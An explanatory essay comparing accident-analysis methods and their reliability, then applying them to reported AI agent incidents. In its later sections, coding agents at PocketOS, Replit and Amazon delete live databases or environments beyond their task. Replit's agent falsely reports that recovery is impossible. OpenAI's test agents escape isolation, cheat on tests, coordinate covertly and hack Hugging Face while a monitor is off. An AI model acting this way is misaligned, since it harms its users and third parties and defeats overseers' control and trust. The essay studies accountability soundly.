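AcciMap had an advantage in the first two columns because the six levels and the seven principles come from Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap. Stanton concedes that AcciMap's good performance on the principles is unsurprising. A panel that cared most about explaining an operator's beliefs or following gradual change would have chosen other criteria and might have preferred another method.

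The three raters, Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, were not independent of the project either. Stanton thanked the other two in his report for their help, and all three later co-wrote the journal version. Their judgements may still be right, and they did not favour EAST, which Stanton had helped to develop. But the report gives only one rating for each item, so readers cannot see where the three disagreed.

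At least one rating, the one for STEP, is puzzling. STEP apparently covers four of the six levels, but according to Stanton's own description it does not represent workplace, management, regulatory or government factors, which would seem to leave only two.

In the journal version, Stanton and colleagues call reliability and validity arguably the most important of their methodological criteria, but say that most of the methods have little or no evidence for either. The ratings therefore show how broad and convenient three experienced users found each method. They do not show whether somebody else would have produced the same AcciMap of this crash, or whether the AcciMap's remedies would save more lives than those from a fault tree.

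### Does studying the system excuse the driver?

Vasquez was watching television, which she knew was against the rules. Investigators who explain her behaviour by her shifts, her tablet and her employer's culture may seem to excuse that choice. Appicharla (2024) notes in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, a later study of the same crash, that some safety researchers object to concentrating on higher-level factors and want front-line errors and management failures kept in balance.

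Many safety organisations try to strike this balance through what they call a just culture. They avoid punishing honest mistakes, partly so that staff will report them, but still hold people to account for reckless behaviour. One way to tell the two apart is the substitution test, in which investigators ask whether a comparable person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing or replacing the individual will do little to prevent a repeat, because the next person is likely to do the same.

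The answer depends on which of Vasquez's actions is being tested. Another driver's attention would almost certainly have wandered too. The NTSB describes people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and research it cites suggests that they get worse when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times, and Uber's cars had travelled it about 50,000 times in total.

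Streaming a show is harder to excuse. The car's camera recorded her taking out a phone and placing it in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, so boredom on that trip cannot explain why she put it there. Uber had covered its phone ban in training and could dismiss operators for breaking it. The NTSB considered her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but also called the 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction. Both descriptions can be true, since months of uneventful driving may have convinced her that watching a show was safe.

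The 18 other drivers show that Vasquez was not alone in using a phone, but not that most drivers would have done so. Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe, so if all 18 worked there, they would have been about 7% of the total. The real share could have been much higher, because Uber checked so few recordings. The report also does not specify whether those drivers were watching shows or glancing at messages. On this evidence, the substitution test excuses a lapse in attention but does not clear Vasquez of blame for using the phone.

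*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, raises another possible defence by questioning whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. An attentive driver would not have needed to, because she would have had at least two seconds by the NTSB's estimate, though that is still a short time.

Even so, that small margin is a reason to look for causes beyond her conduct. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who first noticed Herzberg at that point had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. If a conscientious driver with no phone had looked at the tablet for two seconds at that moment to record something unusual, as the job required, she would have used up the whole margin.

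The substitution test also applies to Uber's managers. A comparable company, Cruise, kept two people in its cars, which suggests that Uber's decision to use one was not inevitable. Uber's managers also had repeated evidence that drivers were using phones, and they could have used the camera in each car to check how often. Vasquez's decision to watch a show while supervising the car and the managers' decisions can both be criticised, and neither excuses the other.

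Her choice is visible in most of the eight analyses. AcciMap, HFACS, Bow-Tie and the fault tree all mention the show. The objection is more persuasive against the STAMP-CAST analysis, which attributes her phone use to failures in Uber's training and procedures. Uber had trained its drivers not to use phones, but its enforcement was weaker. An analyst who had treated her phone use as a deliberate breach might have asked sooner how often drivers got away with it.

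## Do different analysts reach the same findings, and do the findings change what gets fixed?

Stanton's comparison included only one analysis of the Uber crash per method, so it could not show how much the results depended on the analyst. This matters to a supervisor under investigation, whose future could depend on which analyst the company hires. One analyst might find carelessness where another, using the same method on the same evidence, finds an impossible workload.

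Inter-rater reliability is agreement between different analysts on the same case, and intra-rater reliability is agreement between one analyst's first and second attempts at a case. Validity is whether the findings are right. A method that led every analyst to blame the supervisor every time would be perfectly reliable but useless, because its findings wouldn't depend on what caused the accident.

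### Scoring two lists

Suppose two analysts each decide which of ten possible factors contributed to the loss of the database:

| Possible factor | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor approved the command | Yes | Yes |
| The agent requested the deletion | Yes | Yes |
| The credential allowed deletion anywhere | Yes | Yes |
| The backup was on the same disk | Yes | No |
| The prompt showed only the command's text | No | Yes |
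| The company cut the reviewers from two to one | No | Yes |
| Four others, such as a faulty disk | No | No |

Treating A's list as a prediction of B's gives three hits (H, factors both chose), one false alarm (F, a factor only A chose), two misses (M, factors only B chose) and four correct rejections (C, factors neither chose). These counts can produce quite different scores:

- Raw agreement is (H + C) / 10, or 70%.
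- The hit rate is H / (H + M), or 60%.
- The overlap, meaning shared factors as a proportion of all the factors either analyst chose, is 3 / 6, or 50%.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts and runs from −1 to 1, is (HC − FM) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)) = 10 / √600, or about 0.41.

The scores also depend on how many implausible factors are on the list. Adding ten more factors that both analysts reject, such as a lightning strike, would raise raw agreement to 85% and the correlation to 0.58, even though the analysts would still disagree about the backup, the prompt and the staffing cut.

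### Thirty practitioners and the Uber crash

Before *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), only three studies had formally assessed the reliability or validity of systemic accident methods. The 2023 study's 30 participants, who worked in safety or related jobs, analysed the Uber crash twice, four weeks apart, using AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet. AcciNet is a newer method in which analysts attach each contributory factor to a task on a map of the system's work. Each time, participants trained in each method, practised on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, and then worked alone for an hour under exam conditions. Most were new to the methods. Before the training, eight reported medium or high expertise in AcciMap and two in STAMP-CAST.

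The researchers compared all 30 participants with their own earlier work, and compared ten experienced practitioners with one another. The correlations were:

| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

No method came close to a correlation of 0.8, which the researchers counted as strong. STAMP-CAST was significantly more reliable between analysts than the other two methods, so the researchers suggest that practitioners consider it, particularly those who work alone or in small teams.

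When people used STAMP-CAST to analyze the same case twice, a month apart, their two sets of answers agreed about as well as different people's answers did. Differences in outlook or training therefore can't be the whole reason analysts disagree.

Analysts agreed with each other more when using STAMP-CAST than when using AcciMap, mostly because of the second step. In the first step, participants placed each factor at a level of the AcciMap or on a link in the STAMP control structure, and the median hit rates between analysts were similar (0.57 and 0.61). AcciMap users then drew arrows between the factors, and their hit rate fell to 0.27. STAMP-CAST users instead sorted the factors into types of control and feedback failure, with a hit rate of 0.56.

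This is a weakness in AcciMap, because its arrows represent its causal claims. If one analyst draws an arrow from the staffing cut to the hurried approval and another shows both without connecting them, they give different causal accounts of the accident. But drawing arrows was also the harder task, because the 37 factors in the AcciMap exercise made 666 possible pairs, while the STAMP-CAST exercise had 17 factors to sort.

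The study counts 90 comparisons between analysts for each method, but these are 45 pairs counted in both directions, and all of them involve the same ten people. A significance test that treats them as 90 separate results overstates the evidence that the methods differ, although STAMP-CAST may well be the more reliable one.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers gave participants the list of factors, along with a finished control structure for STAMP-CAST. They did this to isolate the effect of the methods, and they acknowledge that participants would have agreed less if they had built their own models. In the lost-database case, this would mean telling every analyst that the company had cut the reviewers from two to one, and asking only how to classify that fact. How the findings treat the supervisor probably depends more on whether an analyst thinks to ask for the staffing records.

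### When analysts find their own factors

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published analyses, made without such a list, of the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The two STAMP studies shared 65% of their causal factors and the two AcciMap studies shared 38%, so agreement was again higher with STAMP. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%.

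These percentages depend partly on judgement. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether "too much cargo" and "poor control of loading" are the same factor, and a stricter reader will find less agreement. An earlier version, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), used the same approach to compare studies of the same accident and reported overlaps of 61% and 31%.

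The two versions also differ on why the studies recommended different remedies. The earlier one attributed the differences to each analyst's focus and knowledge. The later one contrasted the methods, reporting that STAMP produced a wider range of recommendations across several levels, while AcciMap tended towards recommendations about the system as a whole. Two studies per method are too few to tell which explanation is right.

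Analysts may disagree more about some levels of a system than others. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* summarises a healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) in which three teams drew AcciMaps independently. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links, and they were more consistent about the people and physical processes directly involved than about the organisation above them. If that pattern is common, a cautious company that acts only on the findings every analyst shares will address the supervisor's click but not the management decisions behind it, because analysts tend to differ about those decisions.

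The ranking on reliability does not hold for validity. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared participants' analyses with an expert analysis, again using AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet. All three methods had similar, moderate scores, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory even though they had created AcciNet themselves. STAMP-CAST users may therefore agree with each other more often without getting any closer to what an expert would find. The expert analysis is also a judgement, so matching it perfectly would not prove the findings correct.

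### Several methods, one accident

Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP by applying them to the 2008 drowning of six students and their teacher on a guided walk through New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge. The results differed significantly, but a different analyst applied each method, so some of the differences may come from the analysts. The researchers recommended AcciMap with added categories of failure for the field under study.

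*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) tested whether a method based on Reason's model could still compete with AcciMap and STAMP. It analysed the February 2007 derailment at Grayrigg, which killed one passenger. A set of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another, had come apart. An inspection due five days earlier should have revealed the damage, but the local manager who had volunteered to do it forgot to check those points. No one at a review meeting the next day noticed the omission, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

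That manager, like the invented supervisor, was a human safeguard that failed. Underwood and Waterson used a version of the Swiss cheese method developed by Australia's transport accident investigators, which has more neutral language and more room for technical problems. Their chart also included restricted access to the track, short winter days and staffing demands, and, at a higher level, how Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, managed maintenance. All three methods took a systemic approach, which supported Underwood and Waterson's favourable view of the Swiss cheese model. STAMP expressed the theory behind this approach most clearly, while the other two produced more concise diagrams.

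That result is partly due to the official investigators. All three analyses drew on their report, which had already covered managers and the regulator. The AcciMap has nothing at the government level because the report had no information about it. The study design also made the analyses more alike. Underwood did two of them, Waterson did the third, and they then resolved any disagreements together. Grayrigg therefore shows that a Swiss cheese method can represent a thorough investigation, but it is weaker evidence about whether the method would produce one.

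### The methods people use

STAMP-CAST has the best reliability results of these methods but is one of the least used in published research. *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies* (Porter, Dabkowski and colleagues, 2025) repeats the counts from *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us*, which covered 73 studies. Of those, 43 used HFACS, 20 used AcciMap, six used STAMP-CAST and four used FRAM. The counts cover only published research, which may be quite different from what companies do after an accident.

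Porter and colleagues wanted to update that work for serious injuries and deaths, but found only five papers that met their criteria. One was a literature review and another tested car workers' awareness of their situation, which leaves three that applied the methods to accidents:

- An AcciMap study of 100 Australian construction reports found that the reports concentrated on human error and decision-making.
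- An HFACS study of machinery accidents in Brazil found unsafe acts in 90.5% of cases, unsafe supervision in 87.1% and organisational influences in 56%.
- A comparison of AcciMap, FRAM and STAMP on a 2012 refinery accident in California found that STAMP gave the most complete account and the most useful basis for recommendations.

The first two started from other people's investigations, which was also the main weakness of the HFACS study of American aviation accidents. Porter and colleagues conclude that existing methods are complex and hard to apply across industries, and propose a model called SCALE. They report that SCALE has been used on more than 10,000 incidents, but give no evidence that two people using it would reach the same findings. Incident Analytics, the company behind SCALE, funded the review and employed at least one of its authors.

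### Three reports of a falling tool

An analysis usually reaches the people who decide what to change through a written report. *Accident Report Interpretation* (Heraghty, Dekker and Rae, 2018) examines how the report affects their decisions. It uses a real accident on a construction site, in which a worker knocked a 3.8 kg tool off a bolt. The tool fell 16 metres and landed about three metres from another crew, without hurting anyone.

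Each of 93 construction staff read one of three reports and proposed about three corrective actions. The first was the company's own, with the names changed. It described the events in order and included the fact that the workers had brought safety lanyards for their tools but not used them. The researchers wrote the other two. One listed the strengths and weaknesses of the work under headings such as equipment and environment, and the other gave each person's account in their own words.

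| Report | Actions aimed at individuals | Share of actions | Calls for punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's original | 27 of 98 | 27.6% | 4 |
| Focused on the system | 8 of 100 | 8% | 0 |
| Several personal accounts | 5 of 97 | 5.2% | 0 |

One reader of the company's report recommended the "immediate dismissal of mechanical crew". Readers of the other two reports proposed retraining at most. There were only a handful of calls for punishment, though, and they could have come from as few as two people.

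The reports differed in content as well as wording. The second and third included facts that the first left out, which the researchers acknowledge may have moved readers' attention away from the crew. They argue that a report's style determines which facts go into it, because an author who wants a single clear story drops whatever doesn't fit. That is plausible, but it means the experiment tested content and style together. They also cite an experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky that gives some separate evidence that wording matters. People who read a description of crime in a fictional city as a "beast" were more likely to propose tougher enforcement, while those who read it described as a "virus" leaned towards social reform.

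Most actions were "system-focused" regardless of which report people had read, but that category was broad enough to include telling staff about the accident, changing documents and making lanyards compulsory. Several of these would be weak remedies under RCA2, so a report can discourage readers from blaming the crew without leading them to a strong fix. For the lost database, "remind all reviewers of the approval policy" could count as system-focused without changing the credential or the backup.

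### From an AcciMap to a plan

Goode, Read and colleagues (2016), in *Designing System Reforms*, note that investigation manuals give little guidance on turning causes into remedies. They tried to fill this gap with workshops for 30 people, including instructors, managers and officials, from Australia's outdoor-activity sector, which runs guided trips such as school camps and sea kayaking. Participants studied an AcciMap that combined 364 injury incidents, then drew their remedies on a blank AcciMap, with arrows to show which remedies depended on others.

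The groups produced ten plans. Each required changes at three to five levels of the system and gave responsibilities to four to seven kinds of people or organisations. One plan started from the finding that participants' experience and competence had contributed to 24% of the injuries. Under this plan, the education department would give schools time to assess pupils' skills, schools would pass the results to activity centres, and the centres would adapt their trips.

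This is encouraging, but the workshops had no comparison group. The facilitators prompted participants to think about other levels, so the plans were likely to cover more than one. The researchers then marked the plans against criteria from the same theory as the prompts.

None of the ten plans gave decision-makers better feedback on the effects of their decisions, and only two included a way to check whether safeguards were weakening over time. These failures are more informative than the successes, because the facilitators had prompts for these topics too. A similar plan for the invented company might restore the second reviewer and narrow the credential, but give managers no way to notice if the time available for each request shrank again. Goode and colleagues evaluated only the written plans, not whether anyone carried them out or whether injuries fell.

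### What a test with AI agents would need

Very little of this evidence concerns AI. The Uber workshops involved an automated car and its supervisor, but participants were given the factors instead of identifying them, and the study cites the NTSB's preliminary report rather than the fuller final one. The other cases are about ferries, trains, construction sites and the outdoors. *Development and assessment of the reliability and validity* (Igene, 2021) comes somewhat closer, with a version of AcciMap for healthcare incidents related to information technology. None of these studies tested analysts on a language-model agent.

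A direct test could use simulated incidents whose causes the researchers had set. In one, the supervisor would ignore a clear warning despite having plenty of time to respond. In another, the agent would misread a simple instruction and hide the effect of its command from a careful reviewer. In a third, a competent reviewer would receive more requests than anyone could check. An analyst who reported "inadequate oversight" in all three would have failed to distinguish between them, even if other analysts agreed.

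Analysts should have access to the raw material of an investigation, including logs, the approval screen, staffing records and near-miss reports, and be able to interview people. The researchers could record which evidence each analyst asked for. They would need to assign analysts to methods at random, with enough people using each method to separate its effect from individual habits. One group should work without any formal method. None of the reliability studies had such a group, so they cannot show that any of these methods is better than an experienced investigator working without one.

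To test how a report's style affects what gets fixed, researchers could present the same facts and findings in several styles and ask managers what they would change. They could then test those changes. This is easier with a coding agent than with a train, because researchers can restore the server and repeat the incident with a narrower credential or a separate backup.

Changes to the supervisor's job would take longer to test because the tests require real people working through a realistic queue. At the rate assumed in the fault-tree example, a reviewer would see a destructive request only about once every 50 working days. To get results in a reasonable time, researchers would have to plant dangerous commands more often, and reviewers who saw them regularly would probably start reading more carefully than the invented supervisor had reason to.

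## How have recent AI agent incidents been explained?

Experimenters can set the causes of an incident in advance, but after a real incident the first explanation usually comes from someone worried about their reputation or a lawsuit. This was true of four widely reported incidents in 2025 and 2026. The customers, companies and critics quoted below did not use CAST, AcciMap or HFACS, so a reader has to infer each accident model from what the writer counted as a cause.

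### PocketOS: a deletion nobody approved

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

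The agent needed a token, a type of credential, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. This also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings.

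The broad credential and the badly placed backup closely match the invented incident. In that incident, the supervisor approved the command, but Crane does not mention anyone approving this one or say who was supposed to be watching the agent.

Crane blames "systemic failures" at Cursor and Railway. He proposes confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, backups stored away from the data, published recovery times, and safeguards that do not depend on an agent obeying written instructions. His reasoning follows the Swiss cheese model, though he does not name it, since most of these changes add or repair a layer of defence. But every layer he criticises belongs to a supplier, and he does not explain why PocketOS had no recent backup outside Railway. He says he stored the token because he did not know what it could do. A CAST analyst would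 look for that kind of reason, and would also ask what Railway's designers had believed.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway a few days later. The two accounts differ on several points:

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Customers cannot limit a token by operation, environment or resource | Narrower tokens existed, but customers could easily create one with too much access |
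| The deletion | Nothing stood between the request and the loss | The dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older route the agent used did not |
| The backups | They were in the same volume as the data | Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disaster |
| The data | Three months of bookings were gone | Railway recovered everything |

Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single project or environment, which contradicts Crane. An investigator could settle this part of their disagreement by trying to create a token that works only in a test environment. Abdelwahab does concede that "the path of least resistance" produced more access than the work required. Crane also claims that Railway's users had been asking for narrower tokens for years. If so, somebody at Railway probably knew about the problem, and an HFACS analyst would consider the category "failure to correct known problems".

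Abdelwahab's explanation is closer to STAMP than to Swiss cheese. Railway designed its system on the assumption that people and scripts would send requests for a known reason, but an agent acts on its own interpretation of a task. Agents undermined that assumption, just as the new catalyst undermined a design assumption at Shell's plant. Abdelwahab does not say when Railway noticed this, but Crane says the company had promoted a connection for AI agents the day before the deletion.

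Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, explained the incident differently. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes him calling the agent a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token. That phrase puts the blame on the agent and the customer, though Cooper then acknowledged that the older route lacked the delay.

### What the recovery and the "confession" add

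Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes of his conversation with Crane. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that a three-month gap remained, but Crane and Railway have described the data as restored. The incident therefore caused a weekend of disruption, during which Crane rebuilt bookings from payment records and emails, but no permanent loss.

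This changes the result of the but-for test. The off-site copies survived, but Crane did not know about them, and that prolonged the disruption. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Part of the reason, Abdelwahab explains, is that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on Railway's screens. It is less clear when the right person at Railway heard about the loss. Crane's first post quotes an early reply from Cooper, but he later praised Cooper for acting "the moment he found out". An investigation that ended at the deletion would not explain why the disruption lasted as long as it did.

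Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent replied with a list of rules it had broken, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane treats this reply as a confession. In a FreeBSD forum thread, a user called atax1a compared that to saying "my tarot deck confessed to me", objecting that a language model cannot confess.

The objection is slightly overstated, because an investigator can check some of the agent's statements, such as whether anyone had asked it to delete anything. But the agent wrote them after the event, in response to a question that assumed it was at fault. It claimed to have broken a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, but deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Much of the rest of its account describes what it should have done, such as reading Railway's documentation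 first, and Dekker's objection to that kind of explanation applies to machines as well as people.

Crane counts Cursor's rules and PocketOS's rules as two safeguards that failed at the same time. Both were written instructions to the same model, so they were not independent.

Other people blamed Crane, even though nobody had clicked "approve". In sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* on Railway's forum, one commenter suggested that customers would be fine if they did not leave a key in a random file "like this guy did". The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the loss on a decision to give an agent access to the live system. Crane said nobody knowingly made that decision, because the agent found the key by itself.

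Crane did not know what the token could do, and once the agent had used it, he could not undo the deletion himself. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours. This may work better than the confirmations Crane wants because it does not depend on somebody reading a prompt carefully. Somebody must still notice the deletion within two days, but rental businesses with customers at the counter certainly would. Neither Crane's account nor Railway's establishes whether anyone at PocketOS could have seen the agent searching for a token, or how long they would have had to stop it.

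### Replit: an order with nothing behind it

A similar incident had happened nine months earlier, in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using a coding agent from Replit in a 12-day experiment. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered it manually.

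According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and scored the damage at 95 out of 100. The agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, so an investigator would have little reason to trust its account of its own state of mind. Lemkin wrote that Replit "goes rogue", in a post quoted by The Stack.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better recovery tools and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. He also promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. He did not blame Lemkin or explain the deletion only as the agent going rogue. Like Crane, he treated the accident as the result of a missing barrier, in this case one that was his own company's responsibility.

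Masad's remedies are strong, and they show what was wrong with Lemkin's position. Lemkin was paying attention and had given the right order, but the order was only text, which the agent could ignore. A planning mode would have enforced it. He also had to rely on the agent, which had just failed, for information about recovery. In his public posts, Masad does not explain why test and live data had shared a database, or whether anyone at Replit had thought that dangerous before Lemkin's experiment.

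### Amazon: "user error, not AI"

Amazon, by contrast, blamed human employees for an incident in December 2025. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report on the incident. According to that report, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had let its coding agent Kiro make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The resulting outage reportedly lasted 13 hours and affected parts of mainland China.

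In a statement, Amazon attributed a "brief service interruption" to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also denied a newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same, because the underlying problem was a role (a set of permissions) that allowed too much. This resembles the substitution test for Uber's safety driver, with the AI in place of the driver. The argument shows that the permissions mattered, but not that Kiro's choice was irrelevant. An ordinary script with the same permissions would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written that instruction,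 whereas Kiro reportedly chose to delete it. Both the permissions and Kiro's choice can pass the but-for test, and by saying "not AI", Amazon rules out Kiro's choice without explaining why.

The "user" in "user error" could also be either the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever had configured the role. According to The Verge, Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. If so, a permission setting removed the need for a second sign-off, and the engineer may not have known.

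Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. This changes oversight, which suggests that Amazon saw more than a user's mistake, although RCA2 places double checks in its weakest tier of remedies. Amazon also reviews such events internally, so it may have privately answered questions that its public statement left open. It did not say publicly whether Kiro had asked for approval, what the request showed or how long the engineer had to consider it.

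An AWS spokesperson told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*) that "Kiro puts developers in control" because they choose what it may do. OpenAI had similarly promised users "you're always in control" when it launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025. Passi and Singh (2026) quote OpenAI's line in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, as an example of treating the user as the safety mechanism. They argue that effective oversight needs four things: knowledge of what the agent can do, observation of what it is doing, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. A pause button provides only a means of timely intervention, and it is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it.

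Passi and Singh warn that users without these conditions become moral crumple zones. They want companies that build agents to make the agents' work easier to inspect, and companies that deploy them to give supervisors enough time, training and authority. Their evidence comes from a computational biology lab whose researchers test agents and examine the records afterwards, so it applies more to checking finished work than to stopping an agent while it is acting. Their four components still fit the Amazon case well, where describing developers as "in control" establishes at most that they had settings to choose from.

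### OpenAI and Hugging Face: many warnings, no single supervisor

No single supervisor was to blame for the largest of the four incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents that were supposed to stay isolated reached the internet, communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

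OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the incident partly to the company's models, which tried to cheat on their tests, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from other agents. It also attributes the incident to OpenAI itself, where warnings did not reach the right people and these internal tests lacked the protections used on public products.

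This explanation covers more than the agents' behaviour, and parts of it reflect badly on OpenAI. The main test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. The agents' persistence was a fault in the models, but people had chosen to give them tasks that might have no solution and had not trained them well enough to stop.

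OpenAI also had a monitoring system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI later ran it on the records and concluded that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The company says it reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove safeguards that block the agent, but a weaker one for switching off a monitor, which doesn't block anything.

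Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, used OpenAI's disclosures to set out what staff had learned and decided:

| Date | What staff learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was using a message board and had reached the internet | Took no action to shut it down |
| 27 June | A security alert led to the message board | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
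| 5 to 7 July | Agents had compromised a shared internal service | Made partial repairs and resumed testing |
| 19 and 20 July | OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face | Shut down the research models on 23 July |
| 29 July | One copy of a model was still running | |

The table presents the accident as a series of management decisions, which is partly right. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues label the first entry "initial warning signs ignored", which implies that staff recognised the warnings. OpenAI says that people did not yet understand what the message board meant, and that those who led the response on 5 July did not know it existed. A CAST analyst would interview the staff who advised carrying on in June to find out what they thought they were seeing.

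*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) offers the likely explanation that each group saw only part of the problem and responded sensibly to that part. A researcher reading a log saw odd behaviour in one task, security staff saw suspicious use of credentials, and engineers saw a service that had stopped working. The engineers' repair then seemed to justify restarting the tests. Singh compares this to the space shuttle Challenger disaster, in which managers had repeatedly judged technical problems acceptable until one destroyed the spacecraft.

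In STAMP's terms, feedback existed but did not reach a controller with the authority to act on it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this had been uncertain. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop instead. A 30-minute limit would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where there was a day's warning, but too late to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

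OpenAI's account is weakest on who set these conditions. It acknowledges that the monitoring did not cover the tests but does not explain who made that choice or what they knew about the agents at the time. An outside investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, did not answer these questions, because its scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators had therefore accepted a stopping rule, a limit on how far they would trace the causes, before they started.

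### Who benefits from a rogue agent?

Much of the early coverage presented the agents as the main actors. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* collected headlines, including one in which OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own". Fortune (2026) quoted a demand for more detail that included the question "How did it rationalize its behavior?" People wouldn't ask that about failed equipment, and it directs attention to the agent's motives before anyone has asked who was monitoring it.

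Singh objects that calling the agents "rogue" presents their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions in which they worked. He and Passi use the term "delegated discretion" for the freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. He argues that a company that gives an agent this freedom remains responsible for enforcing its limits, even if nobody predicted what the agent would do. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues would describe such incidents as "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards for which a company can be held to account. They warn that investigators who start with the model's behaviour may end up supplying the company with a defence.

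How an incident is explained also matters legally. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted by Straight Arrow News, pointed out that the crime of hacking depends on doing it knowingly. If the agents acted alone, perhaps nobody knew. A lawyer would have a much stronger case if staff had seen repeated warnings and continued the test, although knowing that a test has problems is different from knowing that it will attack another company.

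People can therefore shift blame towards the human or the machine, as they did in the loan and hacking experiments. Amazon's statement shifted it towards a human user, while Cooper shifted it towards the machine by referring to a "rogue customer AI". Both companies also fixed their controls, so they evidently understood that the controls were part of the problem. But someone who heard only "user error" or "rogue AI" would have no reason to look at the permissions, and would retrain the user or replace the model instead.

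### California's explanation

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint, quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

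*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta describing models that cheat, deceive their monitors and attack third parties. He uses this behaviour as evidence against OpenAI, which he says knew about it and continued. Xinhua reports that the state also alleged that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

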